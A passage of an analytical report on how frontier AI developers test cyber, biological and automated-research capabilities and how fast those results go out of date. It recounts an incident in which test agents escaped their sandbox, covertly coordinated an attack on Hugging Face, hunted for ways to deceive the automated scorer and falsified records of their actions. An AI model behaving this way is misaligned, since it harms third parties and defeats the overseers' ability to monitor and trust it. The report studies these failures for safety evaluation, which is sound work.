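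This is much more direct evidence than OpenAI had for its High ratings, although it doesn't cover everything in the definition. The expert tests covered two targets, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its defenses in place), and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Astra had met the definition or come very close. Either way, a result for Sol would have been a poor substitute for testing Astra.

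By then OpenAI had also retired two of the test types it had used to rate GPT-5.4 in March, capture-the-flag exercises and a set of web-application vulnerabilities, because models were scoring too close to the maximum. Scores on those tests could rise little further, however much better the models became.

GPT-5 scored 27% on the capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025, OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and it could not rule out Critical in August 2026. A developer that tested every six months, as Anthropic's former policy allowed, could have missed each change until after it happened. Even a test shortly before release is too late for Critical capability, because the safeguards have to be in place during development. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it reached its August finding, and it had to pause the activities that didn't meet its new security requirements.

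### The Hugging Face incident

The risk during development had become clear a month earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, with certain safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. AI agents running on these models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. On July 21 OpenAI said its models were responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Most of the activity came from the internal model, a prototype OpenAI had never intended to release. Astra was not involved.

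OpenAI had done something similar to skipping a risk domain when it chose what to monitor. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had focused monitoring on frontier models in use inside the company and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it "considered the highest-risk". It had not monitored all the training runs and other work in which models used tools. Capability tests were not among these priorities, although a test of hacking ability has a model work on attacks, often with its safeguards off.

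Concentrating on the largest risks was a sensible way to save money, since OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. But the ranking of risks depended on what staff believed models could do. OpenAI explained in its technical report on the incident that it had chosen the controls on its research environment according to its "understanding of the threat at the time". Like a test score, such a ranking can become outdated, and OpenAI's own tests were showing rapid progress. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol.

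But wider monitoring might not have been enough. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but they decided they didn't need to stop the run. In early July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed cyber testing on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI had treated evidence that its view of the threat was out of date as a series of technical faults. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

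### Whether anyone should have seen it coming

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an article by Alexander Barry, argued that the models' ability to carry out such an attack should not have surprised anyone. Several independent tests had pointed to it. The UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular had seen Sol find unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, Barry adds that the attack did not require a jump in capabilities beyond what people already knew Mythos 5 and Sol could do.

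Barry was writing after the event, when it is easier to pick out the relevant warnings. But the warnings came from tests that researchers had run beforehand, so the argument holds up well, though only for people who were following results from the newest models. Mythos and Sol were far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks, so a forecaster who had extended the trend from the previous generation would have expected much weaker models in July.

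The same break makes it harder to predict when attackers will have this ability without a company's safeguards in the way. The AI Security Institute and Irregular judged GLM 5.2, a model with public weights, to be between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which had come out four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI cautions against inferring that public-weight models will match Mythos after a similar delay, because the leading models' latest gains were much larger than usual.

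The models' use of their ability was harder to foresee. Ajeya Cotra, whom Platformer describes as one of the METR researchers who investigated the attack, wrote in August that she had been very wrong about five aspects of it. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had worked together on the attack. She was also surprised by how much they communicated and by how willing some were to fail their own tasks to help the others.

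Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could find ways to deceive it. Cotra had expected them to be looking for the answers to their test questions. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Her five surprises did not include a model's ability to find and exploit a vulnerability.

Ability and behavior can't be completely separated, though, because coordinating hundreds of agents is itself an ability. The usual benchmarks don't measure it because they test each agent alone on its own task. A developer with accurate, up-to-date results for a single agent could still have underestimated what a large group would achieve.

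The behavior also had smaller precedents. In ExploitGym, 43% of GPT-5.5's break-ins used a vulnerability other than the one in the task. The AI Security Institute had described a model that was accidentally given an impossible challenge and tried to get into the test's own infrastructure. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and one of its teams had noticed. These cases suggested that a capable model might leave its assigned path when a task was very hard or impossible, but they gave little indication that hundreds of agents would do so together.

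A later OpenAI test shows why developers have to measure ability and behavior separately. The company added tempting targets to the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra, which is far better at hacking, never did. Someone predicting Astra's behavior from its hacking scores would probably have expected it to go after the targets more often than Sol. The result is encouraging but limited, since OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about and warns that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model will be reliable in other settings.

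## Biological and chemical weapons: thresholds crossed on paper

OpenAI could measure GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability by having it break into a real browser, but nobody can run the equivalent test for biological weapons because it would mean making a weapon. Researchers instead test models' knowledge, people's written plans and harmless laboratory work, and judge what the results imply about a real attack. In early 2024 the main published studies suggested AI gave attackers little or no help. By July 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models with safeguards meant for a higher level of danger, although neither company had shown that a model had reached its capability threshold.

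### The early studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports RAND's test of two unnamed models available in the summer of 2023. Teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet and eight also had one of the models. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. Plans made with AI averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

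A 95% interval calculated from the 12 teams' published scores for AI's effect on plans runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so its teams went back to searching the web. The result partly reflects that model's safety training, which an attacker might get around. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning an attack was beyond the models' abilities, but cautioned that they had not measured how far beyond, which a developer would need to know to judge how long the result would hold.

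OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants worked alone on five research tasks covering different stages of making a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which ones involved AI. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students.

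Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Such a correction makes sense in most research, since someone who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% standard should expect about one false alarm. But OpenAI acknowledged that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. It also pointed out that in tests for danger, missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

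Some readers took the two studies as evidence of no effect. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, described RAND's study as indicating that language models had no effect on people's ability to make bioweapons. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought both organizations might have overstated their findings, because they had tested planning and access to information but not the making of a weapon. Walsh added that the same differences could have been statistically significant with many more participants.

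The OpenAI result was also likely to go out of date quickly. GPT-4 had no web browsing or other tools in the study, which OpenAI listed as a limitation, and it had not been through reasoning training. Deep research, released about a year later, had web browsing and other tools and had been through reasoning training.

### From "on the cusp" to High

In February 2025 OpenAI rated deep research Medium for biological and chemical risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Helping novices do the same would count as High. OpenAI warned that several of its tests showed models "on the cusp" of High, and it expected them to reach that level soon.

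OpenAI repeated the warning in April, when it rated o3 below High. How close o3 seemed to High depended on which expert score OpenAI compared it with. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, one version of o3 with web access scored 43%, just above the median expert's 42% but well below the experts' consensus score of 54%. OpenAI later lowered o3's score after doing more to remove answers the model might have found online.

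Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the rating precautionary. It reasoned that each recent improvement might look minor, but several together could push a model over the threshold. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the extra safeguards.

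SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tested the agent for OpenAI, found it roughly equal to o3 except on tasks where searching many sources helped. On ten hard questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap overstates the general difference. Seven other experts spent a few hours each with the agent and thought it would most help people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced user's work.

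OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August, while stating that the model was still on the cusp. OpenAI gave its main reason as "organizational readiness" for future updates that might be more capable. SecureBio's scores for the released models show little change since o3:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking version) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
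| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | not given |

OpenAI had rated o3 below High in April, yet o3 did slightly better than GPT-5 on three of the four tests, so a rise in ability can't explain GPT-5's higher rating. OpenAI had started applying the safeguards to models near the threshold without waiting for evidence that they had crossed it.

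Both models scored well above the human experts, who answered questions matched to their specialties. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found a similar rise on public multiple-choice tests, where models were mostly below expert level in early 2023 and then quickly approached perfect scores on most of them. A developer relying on a 2023 score would have badly underestimated what models knew about biology two years later, regardless of how useful that knowledge was to an attacker.

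### Anthropic and the burden of proof

Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the capability threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February, did not need them, but thought that near-future models might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore began preparing early.

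The AI Safety Level 3 safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material, and more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at preventing theft of the model's weights. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. In a passage of the announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the company explained that clearly ruling out the risk was not possible "in the way it was for every previous model".

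Anthropic's test results for Opus 4 were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.55 and 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time without the Level 3 safeguards. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on only 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far below the alert threshold of 27. Anthropic considered the scoring of those questions unreliable because it depended on human graders.

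A planning trial gave stronger evidence. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with access to a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants with Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic presented this as an important update to RAND's result. Better models probably explain much of the change, but RAND's teams had also struggled with refusals, which Anthropic had removed.

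Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute listed no such trial for the other six companies it reviewed.

Anthropic also had to rule out its next level, which concerns help for experts developing new biological threats, and it relied partly on an older model to do so. An outside expert tested Opus 4 over two days and judged it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which had been far from that level. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41. Anthropic sensibly treated this similarity as only weak evidence, because a series of gradual changes can hide the crossing of a threshold, an effect it called "frog-boiling".

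### Trials in laboratories

Written plans leave out the hands-on skill that a real attack would require. A novice may have a correct procedure and still fail because cells die or a sample becomes contaminated. If AI can't help with such problems, high scores on written tests overstate the danger.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic procedures, and found no sign that Claude helped them. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so there was little room for AI to improve the results. Anthropic concluded that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. That conclusion and the finding of no benefit are equally tentative, because the trial had only eight people and the tasks were easy.

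Better trials can take months to plan and run, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes. The paper describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which staff attempted a routine exercise in genetically modifying bacteria, with or without a reasoning model. None of them had done such work before.

The trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger, with 153 novices. Participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Those in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The trial began a month after Anthropic released Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards, so it tested the generation of models that had prompted those safeguards.

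Hong and colleagues found that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). No single task showed a significant difference either. Growing cells came closest, with 69% of the AI group succeeding, compared with 55% of the other group. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average.

Nine completions are too few to measure an effect. The 95% interval for the main result ranges from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps,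 a larger share of the AI group than of the control group got at least that far. This suggests a modest benefit that could easily fail to show up in the completion rate.

Participants' use of the models also limited the gains. The models often produced incorrect genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and participants struggled to get accurate answers. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. By the end, participants with AI had become less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

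The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models do not give novices a very large benefit, but only weak evidence against a modest one. It provides less evidence about people with some laboratory training, whom OpenAI's experts had expected to gain most. It is also already dated as evidence about AI in general, because OpenAI released both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 before the trial's last session.

Results are quite different for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and found that AI helped substantially. Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that AI was removing the knowledge barrier faster than the practical one.

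### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described the resulting problem as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

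Quick tests lose their value once nearly every model passes them. Suppose 95% of models over the threshold pass a test, but so do 80% of those below it. A developer that starts with a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold should raise that estimate only to about 34% after a pass. Years earlier, when models routinely failed the same test, a failure could be good evidence that a model was far from the threshold. A developer can therefore lose its reason for skipping deeper tests without gaining much evidence that the model is dangerous.

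Harder tests would reduce the ambiguity but not remove it, because there is no agreement on how much help from AI is too much. OpenAI admitted in its 2024 study that it did not know what increase in access to information would be dangerous. The same uncertainty applies to increases in laboratory success. Even if a large trial showed conclusively that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to complete a task, developers would have to decide whether that counted as "meaningful" help under their thresholds.

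### What a precautionary rating proves

A precautionary rating does not show that an earlier finding of "not close" was false. RAND and OpenAI may have been right about the models they tested, and GPT-5 may have been below High when OpenAI applied the safeguards. Anthropic said it might remove the Level 3 safeguards from Opus 4 if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. Counting each precautionary rating as a failed prediction would also penalize caution, because a company that waited for proof would appear to have made fewer mistakes.

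The evidence that skipping this domain is a mistake is therefore much weaker than it is for cyberattack. Astra broke into well-defended software, but no published test has had a novice make a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, and no one should run such a test. The existing laboratory results suggest a small effect.

The assumption that new models would be far from the threshold did go out of date. A developer that skipped biological tests in early 2025 because of the GPT-4 study would have been relying on a result that OpenAI's newer tests contradicted. It would have had no basis for saying that deep research or Opus 4 was far from the threshold, even if both were below it. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided that mistake because they kept testing, and they had safeguards ready when the old conclusion no longer held.

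*Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. Acting early was reasonable given how many people a biological attack could kill, but the resulting filters sometimes block legitimate research. The rating also becomes less informative. OpenAI gave it to GPT-5 while considering that model on the cusp, and a year later, in August 2026, was still treating new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, as High in this domain. Readers can't tell from the rating how much the risk grew in between.

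Carrying a High rating forward to a new model is much safer than carrying forward a low one, because the safeguards stay on. But the developer may have less reason to pay for another laboratory trial, since the result would probably not change which safeguards apply. The developer still needs current evidence to judge whether the model has reached the next level, Critical, for which High safeguards may not be enough.

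### Nuclear and radiological weapons

By contrast, OpenAI gave nuclear and radiological weapons lower priority. In February 2025, when they were still part of a tracked category, the company wrote that it focused on chemical and biological threats because these had "the lowest barriers to entry". By April it had moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories. Its July assessment of ChatGPT agent reports tests for biology, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, but none for nuclear or radiological weapons.

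Outsiders could see that older biology results no longer held as models passed one expert baseline after another. The ChatGPT agent assessment gives them no new nuclear score to compare with an old one, though models' knowledge of nuclear engineering may well have improved along with their knowledge of biology.

The need for enriched uranium is a better reason for giving nuclear weapons less attention. But it doesn't apply to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Those may deserve a lower priority for a different reason, which is that they would usually cause far less harm than a nuclear weapon or a pandemic. Grouping the two makes it easy to apply the uranium argument to both.

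Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards cover all four kinds of CBRN weapon, even though the company's tests focused at first on biological ones. Its concern about biology therefore also brought some protection against nuclear and radiological misuse. Extending a filter to another domain takes much less work than testing that domain in depth, though the developer still needs people who know the field well enough to check that the filter blocks the right things.

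## Automated AI research: a threshold met while its measures were failing

When a company assesses its models for automated AI research, it is assessing how much they could help its own staff. Models already write code and run experiments for the researchers who build the next models. If that help speeds up progress enough, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Until November 2026, Anthropic reported that its models were below its threshold for automated AI research. That month it announced that it had met the threshold, about a year after its main tests had stopped being informative.

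### What the thresholds measure

In March 2025 Anthropic set two thresholds for AI research. One was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the other was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add an earlier one that is easier to measure. Under version 3.4, a company-wide finding can come about in either of two ways:

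- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

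Readers could take the earlier wording of the second condition to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities, which is much harder.

OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement is closer to a measure of productivity. A model reaches it if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI rated o3 below High in April 2025. When GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cyberattack in September 2026, no OpenAI model had yet reached Critical for self-improvement. A company could pass OpenAI's High level well before it met Anthropic's threshold, so a rating on one scale is weak evidence about the other.

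### From test suites to staff surveys

Anthropic at first relied on sets of research and programming tasks. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, most of these were *saturated*, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer show how much better a new model was. Anthropic then turned to surveying employees who used the model. It would treat Opus 4.5 as below the threshold if most respondents thought it couldn't do a junior researcher's job and most estimated their productivity gain at less than threefold.

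Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized this rule, under which Anthropic would count the model as below the threshold even if nearly half the respondents said it could replace a junior researcher. He thought even a quarter saying so would be a lot of evidence for a substantial chance that it could. He wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions, survey people who had used the model for more than a week or two, and build tasks that take a person a week or longer.

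Greenblatt nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold. He said he would have been much less sure from the system card alone. His confidence came partly from METR's time horizons and partly from assuming that Opus 4.5 was a fairly continuous step from earlier models. An outside critic therefore had to rely on older models' results because the new model's own tests provided so little evidence. Someone questioned the assumption in a reply, suggesting that Opus 4.5 might have had much more reinforcement learning than the previous Opus models.

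In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was also below the entry-level threshold, which was still in force. It acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on them alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. The report was a sensible precaution, but it addressed what the model might do with its abilities and did not measure them any better.

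METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's Risk Report from the same month, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the evidence was not public, including the research tests and the internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

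Controlled trials are normally better than surveys, but they have become hard to run too. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more software developers were declining to join its trial because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers AI helped most were probably the most likely to decline, which would make the measured benefit too small. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably time their work on each task. METR believed AI was speeding developers up more than in early 2025 but had only very weak evidence of how much.

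### Converting productivity into progress

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a survey in which staff estimated their productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for the question's wording and how long people spent answering it. It also asks Anthropic to say so plainly if it doesn't consider the survey meaningful.

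Even a true fourfold gain could leave Anthropic below its threshold, because researchers' work is only one of the things that improve a model, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase, and partly from better methods. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If experiments and labor matter equally, the pace of new methods rises only with the square root of the speed-up in labor.

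Anthropic's policy gives an example in which training computing and efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Double the rate of progress would be an 81-fold gain. If computing still grows threefold, better methods have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three times their usual pace. Combining this example with Cotra's square root gives a simple formula:

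acceleration of overall progress = (1 + √*L*) / 2

Here *L* is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work. Doubling progress requires an *L* of 9. The formula turns several published figures into rough estimates:

| Basis for the figure | Speed-up of researchers' work | Implied acceleration of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Eightfold rise in code output | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Staff survey on Mythos Preview | 4 | 1.5 |
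| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 |

The top row uses a calculation by METR (2026), which assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding, so an eightfold increase in code speeds up their work by √8. METR cautioned that the true figure could be lower, since AI may write longer code for the same purpose or code that is barely useful. The last row uses informal Slack votes described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR treated those votes as very loose evidence. If staff had overestimated their speed-up by a factor of two, the implied acceleration would be 1.7 instead of 2.2, and Anthropic would be below its threshold.

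The formula also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cotra argues that after several months of fast progress, researchers need a larger speed-up to maintain the same pace, and estimates that they now need perhaps a tenfold one. A productivity survey therefore can't show whether a company has met a threshold for progress, even if everyone answers accurately.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

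METR tried to measure progress more directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing used for training, staffing and the use of AI, including scores for unreleased models. They did not request or receive access to try those models. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic supplied free computing for the analysis.

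Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

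The comparison also depends on which models it includes. When other developers' models were added, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make the later pace look faster. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the points quite well.

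The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a jump at Mythos but the underlying rate didn't change, and that the internal models rule this out. An outsider extrapolating from public scores would have been relying on old results without knowing it.

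METR's estimate of AI's share of the speed-up is weaker than its estimate of the speed-up itself. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff had no consensus on AI's contribution. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR offered no decisive evidence for its guess. Researchers did say that they used to skip some experiments that took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas.

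Readers can't check much of this and have to rely on METR's judgment for the central conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a real concern, since evidence of how a company accelerated its research may also show others how to do it.

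The benchmarks in the index are becoming saturated, and most of their tasks have clear answers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) questions how well the findings apply to more complex work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. The evidence is much more consistent with AI greatly speeding up a company's researchers than with AI doing the research alone.

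### Just under two in August

Anthropic published its own estimate three months before METR did. Its August Risk Report covered February to July 2026 and rated the risk from automated research "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, notes that the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic said publicly that leading indicators showed AI speeding up progress by less than a factor of two.

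METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

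In practice, the difference is whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. The August finding may well have been right, but the estimate of 1.97 was only 0.03 below the threshold and its uncertainty was many times larger than that gap, so nobody could have called Anthropic far from the threshold.

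### The November announcement

Anthropic disclosed the change in documents it filed for its planned share sale. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

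A day earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy's words "observe or expect" allow for this, which is useful because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. By the time several new models have established a faster trend, researchers have been using some of those models for months.

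A forecast is harder for outsiders to check, however. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, what acceleration it expected from them or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Readers who doubt the announcement or think it came too late therefore have no way to find the error. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

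Like the precautionary ratings in biology, the announcement doesn't prove that Anthropic's earlier findings were wrong, but it commits the company to more safeguards. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to check the logs for security threats and for suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

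### How faster research ages every other result

Unlike a mistake about cyberattack, which mainly affects the assessment of that domain, a mistake about automated research also affects how long a developer can rely on its results in every other domain, because the growth rate *g* in the earlier formula is no longer constant.

In the earlier example, a model is three doublings below a threshold and ability doubles every seven months. The developer plans to retest after nine and a half months, when the chance that a new model has crossed the threshold reaches 5%. If AI assistance doubles the pace of progress three months after the test, the expected progress by month seven is about 1.6 doublings instead of 1.0, and the formula, with *s* still at 0.8, already gives a risk of 5%. By the planned retest, the risk is about 24%. The developer made no mistake on the day of the test, and its safety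 buffer was the right size for the pace at the time.

The effect is clearest for cyberattacks and other work done on computers, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. The effect could also cause a finding that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon to become outdated sooner.

The pace could also rise again. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, largely because of METR's report. Others expect the pace to slow because new ideas are getting harder to find or because computing for experiments is short. A developer needs a recent estimate of its own pace to set its testing schedule, but it doesn't need to settle whether the pace will rise.

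Google DeepMind's policy is to judge the risk from automated AI research partly by how much AI has sped up the company's own work, which it can observe every day. Anthropic could also observe its own research daily, yet it acknowledged that it noticed an acceleration only afterward. Staff can tell from daily experience that they are working faster, but it takes several models to show that the models are improving faster. A developer that waits for that trend before shortening its test intervals will still be using the old, slower rate during the months when its other results are going out of date fastest.

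## How often the judgment has proved wrong

No published study appears to report how often skip decisions have proved wrong. Measuring this would require a list of those decisions and a later in-depth test of each skipped model. The error rate would be the share of those models found to be over the threshold. Some indirect evidence exists. OpenAI has repeatedly rated its models in the same few domains, so anyone can check how long its "below this level" findings lasted. Forecasters have also made numerical predictions about AI progress, and actual progress has outpaced many of them.

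### Gaps and biases in the record

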